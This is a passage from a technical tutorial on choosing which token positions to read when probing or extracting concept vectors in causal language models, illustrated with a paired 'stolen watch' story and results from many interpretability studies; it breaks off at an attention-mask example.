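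Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover, but did worse than using the last token alone when Morand and colleagues tested for facts about the thing named. For that test, they trained a linear map from a landmark's state to its country's state. The worse result on facts favours reading the last token, because a concept vector concerns what a character is like rather than how the name is spelled.

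Ordinary phrases have the same difficulty. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that "black hole" and "black coffee" share their first token. If the preceding text is about gravity and trapped light, "hole" is easy to guess. When they gave models a text of indirect clues plus the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9 percent of cases. The models are guessing from the prefix, and the guess would be wrong if the text continued with "coffee".

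To get a vector for a complete phrase, Gong and colleagues read the states at tokens after it. They placed the phrase in a fixed prompt, followed it with the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris", subtracted what is typical of each position from the states in that sentence, and combined the results. To check the method, they took 500 words that are normally single tokens and split each in two, for instance "airport" into "air" and "port". Across five models, the resulting vector identified the unsplit word's direction among all 500 in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases. Using the first fragment alone succeeded in 29.0 to 58.2 percent of cases, and averaging both fragments succeeded in 23.4 to 66.8 percent.

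Those two baselines appear to use the fragments' directions in the vocabulary rather than states read at the fragments, so the gap does not measure what a state at "air" contains. The experiment does show that states in a neutral passage after a phrase can identify the whole phrase.

### The usual choices

Researchers read a single position or pool several. The following table compares the common options for a text with marked evidence.

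| What to read | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of a mention after the evidence | Ties the reading to one character | The text may not name the character again |
| End of the sentence | Often the same full stop in every text | Does not separate the people in the sentence |
| Last token of the text | Has all the evidence upstream | The text may have moved on to other matters |
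| Chat-template tokens | Identical in every prompt, and after the whole text | Their states also prepare the model's reply |
| Average over all tokens | Needs no choice of position | Includes every state from before the evidence |
| Average after a cut-off | Drops the opening of each text | A fixed cut-off is too early for some texts |
| Maximum over tokens | Can find a short passage anywhere | Rises by chance in longer texts |
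| Token with most attention to the evidence | Can differ from layer to layer | Ignores information that arrives through other tokens |

For a character concept such as guilt, the first option has an advantage that may not show up in accuracy figures. A probe at the end of a story may detect that there is a thief without identifying the thief. If the watch story continued "Edmund locked the door", "Edmund" would be a good place to read, since it refers to one person and comes after the reveal.

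### Template tokens that follow the same evidence

Chat models use template tokens to mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. The tokens that open the assistant's turn come after everything the user wrote, so they always meet the requirement, but they can still give very different results.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested this on 512 concepts with Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 400 prompts that asked for thoughts on a general statement, and began half of them with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". Every prompt ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the role label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. At each token, they extracted a vector with a Recursive Feature Machine,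 which trains a nonlinear predictor and finds the direction its output is most sensitive to. They added the vector to the model's states and checked whether its replies expressed the concept. The table gives the share of concepts for which this worked.

| Token read | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Academic experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
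| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

All four tokens come after the instruction, so causal attention allows any of them to carry the vector, but we can't predict from this which position will work. Reading at the closing marker instead of the opening one, two tokens earlier, raises the result for moods from 72.5 to 99.0 percent and lowers it for fears from 74.5 to 10.3 percent.

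The last row comes from a rule that picks a token separately at each layer ℓ:

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t} \; \max_{p} \sum_{j=1}^{P} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

Here *j* runs over the *P* tokens of the instruction, *p* over the prompts that contain it, and *t* over the four template tokens. $A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight that position *t* gives to position *j*. For each template token, the rule sums the attention to the instruction on each prompt and keeps the largest sum. It then picks the token with the highest result. This works for 78.2 percent of concepts on average, compared with 61.3 percent for the best fixed token. Davarmanesh and colleagues reached about 95 percent by also changing the training labels and the choice of layers.

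A researcher could apply the same rule to a story by replacing the instruction with the marked evidence. In a causal model, positions before the first marked word give the evidence exactly zero attention, so the rule cannot pick them. It could still pick a position partway through the evidence, such as "was" in "The thief was Edmund", so the researcher should restrict it to positions at or after *e*. The sum does not account for information that may reach a token through an intermediate one, and a high weight does not show what the token takes from the evidence.

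The experiment also measured steering, not detection. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found in three models that the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment differs from the one that best changes the model's behaviour. So a position that yields a good steering vector still needs testing for detection before anyone uses it for readings.

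States at template tokens can also change quickly because the model is computing its reply. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose between short-term and long-term options. At the marker that closes the user's turn, the states for the two kinds of choice overlapped heavily. Three tokens later, at "assistant", they had separated cleanly. The options came before both positions, so the model apparently used the tokens in between to choose between them.

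The evidence for this comes from plots of a few leading directions, and hidden states that overlap in such a plot may still differ along another direction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also decode the reliability of a chain of reasoning, an unrelated property, from the same tokens with about 95 percent accuracy. Template positions therefore suit concepts about the coming reply. When the concept is a fact about a character, the states at these positions contain much that is unrelated to the story.

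### What averaging does to the signal

Suppose a text of 200 tokens completes its evidence at token 150, and each of the 50 states after that differs by a vector *d* from the corresponding state in a version with the opposite ending. If the two versions are identical up to token 150, the averages over all tokens differ by

$$\frac{150 \cdot 0 + 50 \cdot d}{200} = \frac{d}{4}$$

Averaging over all token positions keeps a quarter of the signal. This does little harm when extracting a vector from pairs that share a prefix, because the first 150 states cancel exactly. The difference still points in the right direction, and scaling it to length one removes the effect of the shrinkage.

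If the texts are unmatched, the first 150 tokens don't cancel. Suppose most of the guilty characters appear in stories about shops and most of the innocent ones in stories about ships. Those tokens then differ in topic but not in guilt. The average keeps the full topic difference but only a quarter of the guilt difference, so the resulting "thief" vector may mostly separate shops from ships.

Dilution also affects the reading of a single text, even when the vector is good. Suppose guilt adds 1 to the reading at each token after the evidence. Suppose also that the topic shifts all the readings in a text by a random amount with standard deviation 1, and that each token adds independent noise with standard deviation 2.

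| What to average | Signal | Noise | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 tokens | 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| The 50 tokens after the evidence | 1 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| One token after the evidence | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

Averaging removes most of the noise that varies from token to token but none of the shift that all the tokens share. With these invented numbers, one well-placed token does better than the average over the whole text, and the average over the 50 well-placed tokens does better than both. Without the topic shifts, the whole-text average would have a ratio of 1.77 and the single token only 0.5. A researcher who has balanced the topics can therefore average over more tokens than one who has not.

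Averaging over the whole text makes more sense when the aim is to measure how much of the text concerns the concept, because sentences about other things should then lower the score. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, assembled paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about environmental, social or governance matters. The averaged score of a linear probe tracked the number of relevant sentences better than a score from concept vectors did.

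### The emotion-vector recipe

Marking the evidence in every text is slow, and a fixed cut-off is a faster substitute. The best-known example comes from Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, who used one to extract vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) follows their method closely and describes it step by step.

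The recipe starts with 205,200 short stories that Claude wrote to depict one emotion each, with 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions. For each story, the researcher averages the states at a given layer from the 50th token onward. The researcher then averages these results over all the stories for emotion *e* to get $\mu_e$, and subtracts $\bar{\mu}$, the mean over all 171 emotions.

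The last step removes directions that have little to do with emotion. The researcher runs the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, finds the leading principal components of its states there, and keeps enough of them to explain half of the variance. If the columns of *U* are these components, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = (I - UU^{\top})(\mu_e - \bar{\mu})$$

The main analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

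Hollowell says that a story's emotional content is reliably established by the 50th token. That is plausible for stories written to depict an emotion, but it needs checking. Hollowell read 300 of the stories he had generated to the same design and found that 298 clearly depicted their emotion. He assessed whole stories, however, so the result doesn't show how many had depicted it by token 50.

The cut-off can fail badly on other texts. In the 200-token example, starting at token 50 raises the share of the signal only from a quarter to a third, because 101 of the remaining 151 positions still contribute nothing. The watch story has only 29 tokens, so starting at token 50 leaves none to average.

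Balancing the topics probably does more than the cut-off to keep topic out of the emotion vectors. Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so subtracting the overall mean largely removes topic differences. Any neutral openings included in the average would then mostly shorten the vectors without turning them towards a topic.

Later studies differ in whether and where they apply the cut-off. Hollowell keeps it for Gemma 2 27B. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) also start at position 50 for stories, but average over all the tokens of an image. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) describe a plain average across tokens, with no cut-off.

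Dropping the cut-off did not obviously worsen Van der Ben and colleagues' results. Sofroniew and colleagues had found that the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Van der Ben and colleagues got 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 in the open model Apertus-8B, while Hollowell, who kept the cut-off, got 0.72. But the studies used different models, stories and sets of human ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues also reported the highest correlation across all layers, whereas Hollowell fixed the layer in advance. Isolating the effect of the cut-off would require extracting vectors from the same stories and model with and without it.

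### Reading only the strongest tokens

Using the maximum token score avoids dilution, and nobody has to mark the evidence in a new text. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) take the scores of tokens that human or dataset labels assign to a concept and set a threshold that only a small share of them exceeds. With 1,000 labelled tokens and a share of 5 percent, the threshold lies near the 50th-highest score. A new text counts as containing the concept if at least one of its tokens passes the threshold.

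The table compares this method with other ways of reading the same concept vectors in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. Results on the three text datasets are given as F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Last token | Average | Random token | Strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| iSarcasm | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
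| GoEmotions | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The strongest tokens clearly perform best on two of the datasets, but on iSarcasm their lead over a random token is within the margin of error. For GoEmotions, the best threshold usually kept only the top 2 to 10 percent of labelled tokens, which Goldberg and colleagues attribute to weaker tokens diluting the signal.

In one study, many tokens inside a labelled passage scored no higher than tokens from texts without the concept. Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a causal model. A label for joy may cover all of "I am so happy for you", but the text up to "I" gives no evidence of joy. A probe trained on every token in a labelled passage is therefore trained on some states that cannot contain evidence of the concept.

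The maximum score tends to rise with the number of tokens read. If the noise at each token is independent and normally distributed, the largest of 20 scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 200 averages 2.75. Scores of neighbouring tokens are rarely independent, so the real increase is smaller, but a long innocent story can still outscore a short one. Comparing texts of similar length avoids this problem.

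The highest score may also fall on an unexpected token. Hollowell searched ordinary documents for the tokens that most strongly activated each emotion vector and found that at least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept by themselves. Even in documents that named the emotion, the peak fell on its name only 6.1 percent of the time. These peaks need not be errors, since a comma's state can carry what the words before it established, but their location is poor evidence about which words, or which character, the concept belongs to.

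Direct comparisons of the last token with the maximum have given mixed results. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum did in all three of their models. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best accuracy from the last token for environmental sentences (0.951), but from the maximum for social and governance sentences (0.922 and 0.864).

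The difference between the tasks may explain part of this. Whether an answer is true depends on the whole answer, and only the last token can attend to all of it, while a single phrase can show that a sentence is about corporate governance. Sadeghi and Becker also fitted their directions to last-token states, which favours that position, whereas Goldberg and colleagues applied one set of vectors to every position. "Maximum" can also refer to two operations. Goldberg and colleagues take the highest score of any token, but Hazenoot and colleagues pool the states into one vector before scoring it. If they do this in the usual way, by keeping the largest value of each component, the result may not resemble any actual token's state.

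None of these comparisons establishes which position is best for a new concept. A researcher can choose one by testing several positions at or after *e* on one set of texts, then measuring the accuracy of the best one on texts not used to choose it.

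## Comparing vectors from a first mention and a later one

To see how much the reading position matters in a particular model, a researcher can compare vectors read at two mentions of a character's name in the same text, one before the evidence and one after it. Causal attention prevents the first mention from carrying information from the later evidence, so a result that seems to show otherwise points to a fault in the experiment. The result at the later mention has to be measured, because the model's state there can contain the evidence but may not.

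### Building the pairs

Each pair consists of two texts that share an opening, give opposite evidence, and then continue with the same sentence about the character. For example:

> At eight Edmund opened the shop with Martin. By noon the silver watch was gone. Edmund had taken it, and Martin had not. At six Edmund locked the door.

In the second version, the third sentence is "Martin had taken it, and Edmund had not." Both versions contain the same words in a different order. If each name is one token, the first "Edmund" is at position 3 and the last is at position 30 in both.

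Word order could still reveal the answer, because the third sentence always names the thief first. Half of the pairs should therefore use "Martin had not taken it, but Edmund had" and the same sentence with the names swapped.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Tokenise both versions and check that their token ids match up to the start of the evidence.
2. Find the token positions of the first and last "Edmund".
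3. Run each version on its own and save the states at both mentions, at every layer.
4. Subtract one version's first-mention state from the other's. The result should be zero at every layer, apart from rounding.
5. Train a separate probe for each mention on some of the pairs, and test it on the others.

For the second step, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends locating a word by its character position in the original text. Many tokenisers encode a word differently at the start of a text than in the middle, so a search for particular tokens can miss it. The toolkit's code picks the token that contains the word's first character, but for a name of several tokens the last one is usually the better choice. The code also keeps only the first occurrence of a word in each document, so reusing it unchanged on characters'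 names would collect only first mentions.

The test also needs two controls. In the first, the evidence comes before the opening sentence: "Edmund was a thief, and Martin was not. At eight Edmund opened the shop with Martin." The researcher again reads the vector at "Edmund" in the opening sentence. If a probe separates guilty from innocent here but fails in the main pairs, the order of the text explains the failure. The evidence has to name Edmund. If it were "The man who opened the shop was a thief", the text would not identify Edmund as that man until "opened", one token after his name.

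The second control varies which other character is guilty and keeps Edmund innocent. In the main pairs, Martin is innocent whenever Edmund is guilty, so a probe at Edmund's name could get every answer right by reading Martin's guilt. The control texts say "Clara had taken it, and Martin had not" or the reverse. Edmund is innocent in both, so a probe that reads his guilt should give the same answer for both texts. A probe that reads Martin's guilt will classify Edmund as guilty when Clara is the thief.

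### Exactly 200 out of 400

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 200 pairs, or 400 texts. Let $h_i$ be the state at the first mention in pair *i*, which is the same in both versions, and let $f(h_i)$ be the probe's answer, 1 for guilty and 0 for innocent. The number of correct answers is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{200} \Big( \mathbf{1}[f(h_i) = 1] + \mathbf{1}[f(h_i) = 0] \Big) = 200$$

For every pair, exactly one of the two terms is 1, even if the probe is a large neural network trained on the same 400 texts.

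Random guessing would also average 200 correct answers, but with a standard deviation of 10, so a score of 207 would be unremarkable. A probe at the first mention should score exactly 200, so even 201 indicates an error.

At the first mention, both versions in every pair get the same score. At the later mention, the researcher can count the pairs in which the guilty version scores higher. If the state contains nothing relevant, the count should be about 100 of the 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations above 100.

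The exact result depends on keeping both versions of a pair in the same set, either training or test. If they are split, a probe can memorise the training version's label and apply it to the test version, which has an identical state but the opposite label. For example, a probe that copies the label of the most similar stored state scores 0 out of 400 when each text is tested against the other 399, because the closest match is always the other version of the same text.

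Researchers often keep only the texts a model answers correctly. Dropping the other texts one at a time can also unbalance the two classes. If 180 guilty versions and 140 innocent ones remain, a probe that always predicts "guilty" is right 56 percent of the time. Dropping the whole pair whenever the model fails on either version keeps the classes equal.

### False differences and false successes

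When the two first-mention states differ, or a probe there beats 50 percent, the pattern of the error usually identifies the cause.

| Cause | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The tokeniser splits the name differently because the next characters differ | The token ids differ, and so do the vectors before the first layer |
| Padding shifts positions, or the model attends to it | The difference disappears when each text runs on its own |
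| The index is wrong, for instance by one | The token at that index is not the last token of the first mention |
| Rounding | The difference is tiny and shrinks further in higher-precision arithmetic |
| Labels correlate with openings | A classifier given only the opening text also beats 50 percent |
| Later text reaches earlier states | The ids match, but a difference appears inside the model and persists in higher precision |

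An index that is off by one does no harm in the example above, because the versions stay identical for 14 tokens after the first "Edmund". It would matter if the evidence followed immediately, as in "Edmund stole the watch" and "Edmund sold the watch". The probe would then read a token that contains part of the answer, and would appear to succeed at the name. A neutral sentence between the name and the evidence prevents this, but not if the code counts from the end of the text or finds the last "Edmund" instead of the first.

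Rounding errors usually do not harm a probe's accuracy, but they can produce a false concept vector. At the first mention, the difference between the mean states may be a very short vector of rounding errors instead of exactly zero, and scaling it to length one makes it look like any other concept vector. The researcher should therefore check its length before scaling. If two versions of the text have equal length and run separately on the same hardware, they will usually give identical numbers, so the difference will be exactly zero and cannot be scaled.

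The baseline trained on the opening text matters most when the stories are not exact pairs. If a language model wrote the guilty and innocent stories separately, it may have given the guilty characters more suspicious openings, which a simple classifier that counts words in the opening can detect. With exact pairs, this classifier must also score 50 percent, so a higher score means that some stories are not exactly paired.

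A probe can legitimately beat this baseline on unpaired stories, because the model has learned much more about names and suspicious behaviour than a word-counting classifier can learn from a few hundred openings. Neither should predict guilt better than the information in the openings allows. A stronger baseline is to give the opening to another language model and ask how likely the character is to turn out guilty.

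### First and last mentions in an encoder

Studies that read one concept vector at both mentions in the same text seem to be rare. In the closest comparison, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained probes on the encoders of BART and T5, which are bidirectional rather than causal. One of their datasets came from TextWorld, which generates text-based games where a player does things such as opening chests and picking up keys. The probes had to recover the facts about the game world at the end of a transcript. The table shows how often they got every fact right.

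| Mentions read | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| Last | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| Average of all | 48.7% | 53.8% |

A baseline that assumed nothing had changed since the start scored 9.7 percent. Vectors from the first mention scored far higher, only 5.5 to 7.1 points below those from the last mention. This fits an encoder whose early states can draw on later moves.

The scores are weak evidence of where the encoder stores the facts about a particular object. Li and colleagues also read each object's facts from the mentions of a different, randomly chosen object. On the texts where they could compare the two methods, BART's score stayed at 50.2 percent and T5's fell only from 53.8 to 50.4 percent.

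The other dataset gives clearer evidence that later text affects the states at a first mention. Each text lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The probes predicted each beaker's final contents from the states at its initial description, which comes before any instruction. They were right for 75.0 percent of beakers in BART and 75.5 percent in T5, compared with 62.7 percent for assuming no change.

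Li and colleagues then ran, in effect, a shared-prefix test. They wrote two texts with the same initial descriptions, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced the first text's states at the second beaker's description with those from the second text. The model then wrote further instructions. The share that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 37.9 to 75.4 percent in T5 and from 20.4 to 57.7 percent in BART. The same words at the same positions therefore had different states, and the difference affected what the models wrote. In a causal model, the replacement would have no effect.

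### Facts that stay where the text states them

In a causal model, the vector at a later mention can contain the evidence, but the model may not need to store it there. Any later token can attend to the words that stated the fact, so the model can retrieve the fact later, when a question makes it relevant.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traces this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds. In one example, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. All the patching experiments used 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

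The model appears to give each character, container and drink a marker for whether it came first or second. At the word "beer", the state combines the markers of the first character, the first container and the first drink. To locate this combination, Prakash and colleagues replaced the two drinks' states with states from a story that told the same events in the opposite order. The model named the wrong drink most reliably when they did this at layers 33 to 38. So the link between a character and a drink is in the drink's state. The character's name comes earlier in the sentence, and causal attention prevents its state from including information about later words.

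To answer a question about a character and a container, the model copies their markers to the final token, a colon, and uses them to find the matching drink. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. They tested it with a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the right answer became tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the state at the colon from the second story into the original. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", so the state contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original but the right answer to neither story. In those layers, the state directed the model to the first drink without specifying what it was.

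Although the colon comes after both the story and the question, its vector doesn't contain the answer until the late layers. There is even less reason for a later mention of a character to contain it, since the model can use the name to find the fact elsewhere. Prakash and colleagues suggest that deferring the lookup is a sensible strategy for a model that processes text without access to what follows. Working out the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful.

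The facts in these stories never change once stated. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts in which facts do change. Each text lists the contents of seven numbered boxes, then describes objects being put in, taken out or moved between boxes, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". There are 100 possible objects, and a box holds at most three.

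If a model updated its record of a box each time the text mentioned it, a probe should be able to read the box's contents at that point from the second or third occurrence of its number. Tang and colleagues trained probes on those occurrences, one for each object. The number always comes at the end of its phrase, so all the evidence comes before it. The table compares the results with readings from the final phrase. Accuracy counts only objects that the text mentions. Recall is the share of the box's contents that the probes identify, and precision is the share of their "in the box" predictions that are correct.

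| Model and token read | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number at an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the final phrase | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, "the" at the end | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number at an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |

The 88 percent accuracy is misleading because most of the objects are not in the box, so a probe can score well by nearly always answering "absent". Precision is only 13 percent, which means about seven out of eight "in the box" answers are wrong. CodeLlama's probes do much better at the final "the", where the model has to name an object, but the contents of the other boxes remain hard to read there. Probes for the contents of the box in question reached nearly 90 percent accuracy, while probes for the location of every mentioned object were right less than 30 percent of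 the time.

This is the best evidence here that a state must come after a piece of information to carry it, but that coming after it is not enough. It has two weaknesses. Tang and colleagues probed the box numbers only at the last layer, which they chose because probes at the final "the" worked best near it. The record at a box number could be clearer in the middle layers. The models also often failed at the task. CodeLlama gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes in at most 28.5 percent of cases, depending on the number of changes. A model that tracks the boxes poorly will have poor records of them at any position.

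The box numbers carry information about the event in their own phrase. At the "2" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", another set of probes could detect that the jar had been removed, most clearly at around layers 5 to 10. These signals did not accumulate from one phrase to the next.

When Tang and colleagues erased that signal at the word "jar", CodeLlama again listed the jar among the box's contents. Erasing it at the "2" had no such effect, so the model did not use the signal at the box number. The model seems to mark the jar as removed without regard to the box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that it would leave out an object even when told to remove it from a different box. They wrote texts in which the hat was in Box 3, told the model to remove it from Box 0, and asked about Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left out the hat in 84 percent of cases and Llama in 49 percent.

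A model could likewise keep the record of Edmund's theft at "taken" or "watch". It could then correctly answer who took the watch even if the reading at his later name was weak. Nobody has shown this for guilt or other character traits, which may behave differently from the contents of a box.

### What a later token contains and what the model uses

Models copy some information about characters to later tokens. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They read the state at the full stop of each sentence, at layer 45 of 64, and trained probes to recover the traits of the current character and all earlier ones. No prompt contributed states to both the training and test data.

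The probes recovered the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except for the first one, whose trait remained readable long afterwards. The vector at a full stop in Bob's description can therefore encode Alice's trait as well as his, so the test above needs a control for Martin's guilt.

The same trait lies in different directions for the current character and the previous one. The probe weights for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" were almost unrelated, as were those for the other traits (an average correlation of 0.11). Probes with one set of weights for every position averaged 29.7 percent accuracy over all characters and positions, while probes with four sets and a trained rule for choosing between them reached 56.3 percent. A vector extracted while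 the text describes a character may therefore miss the same trait a few sentences later, even if the state still contains it. Training a separate probe at each mention reduces this risk.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested whether the model uses the copied information. They gave it lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked whether anyone was tall. When Alice was not tall, replacing the states at her sentence with states from a list in which she was tall pushed the answer towards "yes". Replacing the states at Bob's sentence had almost no effect, although Bob's tokens also contained Alice's trait. The results were the same when they asked for the name of the tall character. The model did use the copies for other purposes, including identifying who came after Alice and detecting that two neighbours had opposite traits.

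Successfully probing the state at a later mention therefore does not show that the model would use that state to answer a question about the character. To find out, a researcher can patch the later-mention state from the guilty version into the innocent one and ask the model who took the watch. If the answer stays the same, the model is probably relying on other tokens.

This study is a limited guide to later mentions. Its descriptions of later characters did not repeat the earlier characters' names, so it remains unclear what Alice's own name would carry if it appeared again. Newer models may also store such information differently. Bogdan and Lindsey gave various models sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which one word must be linked to two people. Qwen3-32B answered questions about them barely better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded.

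Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, intervened at two mentions of the same name in a causal model. Their test sentences, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", should continue with "Mary". They replaced the state at one mention of "John" with a random vector of the same length, in layers 3 to 5 of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" early in training, when the model still preferred the wrong name, and again at the end of training.

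| | After 2,000 steps | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference without intervention | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| Change from replacing the first "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Change from replacing the second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |

In the trained model, the second "John" helps to rule John out as the answer. The state at the first "John" cannot contain the information that the name will appear again, and removing that state makes the model favour the correct answer, "Mary", even more. Early in training, the second mention also pushed the model towards the wrong name. A later mention can therefore make the answer worse, even with more text to draw on, if the model has not yet learned to use that text.

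Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the state at the second "John" with one from a sentence that had a different name there. At the end of training, the change was −4.123, almost the same as with the random vector, so the effect came from losing the original state, and the substituted name contributed almost nothing. The same check applies to the watch story. If patching in the guilty version's state changes the model's answer, a random vector of the same length should have a smaller effect. Otherwise, the patch may only have damaged the state.

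### When the later mention shows nothing

If a probe at the last "Edmund" does no better than chance, the researcher should first check the control that puts the evidence before the opening. If the probe fails there too, that suggests it cannot detect guilt at a name in this model, or that it needs more training texts. If the probe succeeds on the control, the later sentence may be the problem, because locking a door has little to do with theft. A sentence such as "At six Edmund went home with a full bag" might make the model more likely to use the evidence. The new sentence must still be identical in both versions.

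The next step is to add a question at the end, such as "Did Edmund take the watch?", and read the state just before the answer. If the model answers correctly and a probe separates the versions there, the model retrieves the fact when asked. If the model answers wrongly, reading the state at a different position is unlikely to help.

The state at that final token also encodes whether the next word will be "yes" or "no", and a probe can succeed by detecting only that. Half of the texts should therefore use the question "Did Edmund leave the watch alone?", so that "yes" means guilt in one half and innocence in the other. A probe that detects only the next word will then score 50 percent overall.

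## Putting the evidence before the token that is read

Researchers sometimes need to read an early token, for example to label every name in a document or to compare characters at the opening sentence of several hundred stories. With causal attention, the evidence then has to come before that token. The researcher can rewrite the text so that the evidence comes first, give the model the text twice and read the second copy, place a summary before the text, or change the attention mask so that early positions can draw on later ones. The first three methods change only the input, while changing the mask produces a different model.

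### Moving the evidence to the front

The watch story could begin "The thief was Edmund. At eight Edmund opened the shop", much like the control texts that put the evidence before the opening. This adds only one short sentence, but the mention of Edmund in the original opening sentence is no longer his first. It also changes the story, since readers now follow a known thief through his day instead of wondering who took the watch.

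The order of a prompt's parts can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 causal models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. Across four datasets, the models averaged 69.26 percent correct when the passage came before the question and its four options, but 54.54 percent when it came after them, which is about what they scored with no passage.

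Like Edmund's first mention, the options in the passage-last prompt come before the evidence, so their states are the same whatever the passage contains. The last token of the prompt can still attend to both the options and the passage, so the model can answer correctly, but it has to match the options to the passage at that one position.

Ok and Lee tested two other explanations and found little support for either. The first was that models may have been trained on more passage-first prompts, particularly during instruction tuning. The gap was almost the same in base models (14.70 points) as in instruction-tuned versions (14.12), and adding five worked examples to the passage-last prompt raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second was that models may fail to retain the options while processing the passage. When prompted to repeat the options, they did so correctly 94.7 percent of the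 time with the passage last and 93.5 percent with it first.

Causal attention fits the results better. Flan-T5 models, whose encoder reads the whole prompt bidirectionally, had a gap of only 2.30 points. Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, had almost none. Encoders such as BERT had none either, but a comment by Ok and Lee suggests that these scored close to chance, and a model that guesses has little accuracy to lose. They also intervened directly in the causal models:

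| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.26% |
| The same, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 42.46% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.54% |
| The same, with option states patched in from the passage-first prompt | 60.49% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.76% |

The 26.8-point drop from blocking attention probably overstates how much that attention helps. The options cannot attend to the passage in the passage-last prompt either, yet accuracy there is 12 points higher. The models were not trained with such a mask, which may itself have lowered accuracy. Patching and repeating the options are more informative because they improve the answers. Repeating the options recovers just over half of the gap, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

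Reordering can also be automatic. *ReverseEOL* (2026) gives a model the words of a text in reverse, with an instruction explaining the reversal, and combines the resulting vector with one from the normal order. In the reversed watch story, "Edmund was thief The" would come before the opening sentence. But backwards text is unlike most of what a model learned from. The method also produces one vector for a whole text, so it offers no evidence about readings at a name.

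### Why a second copy can contain the ending

Suppose a researcher gives a model the three-token text "Edmund stole it" twice. In the following matrix, each row is a position that collects information and each column is a position it might draw on. A 1 means the causal mask permits the connection.

$$\left[\begin{array}{ccc|ccc} 1&0&0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ \hline 1&1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1 \end{array}\right]$$

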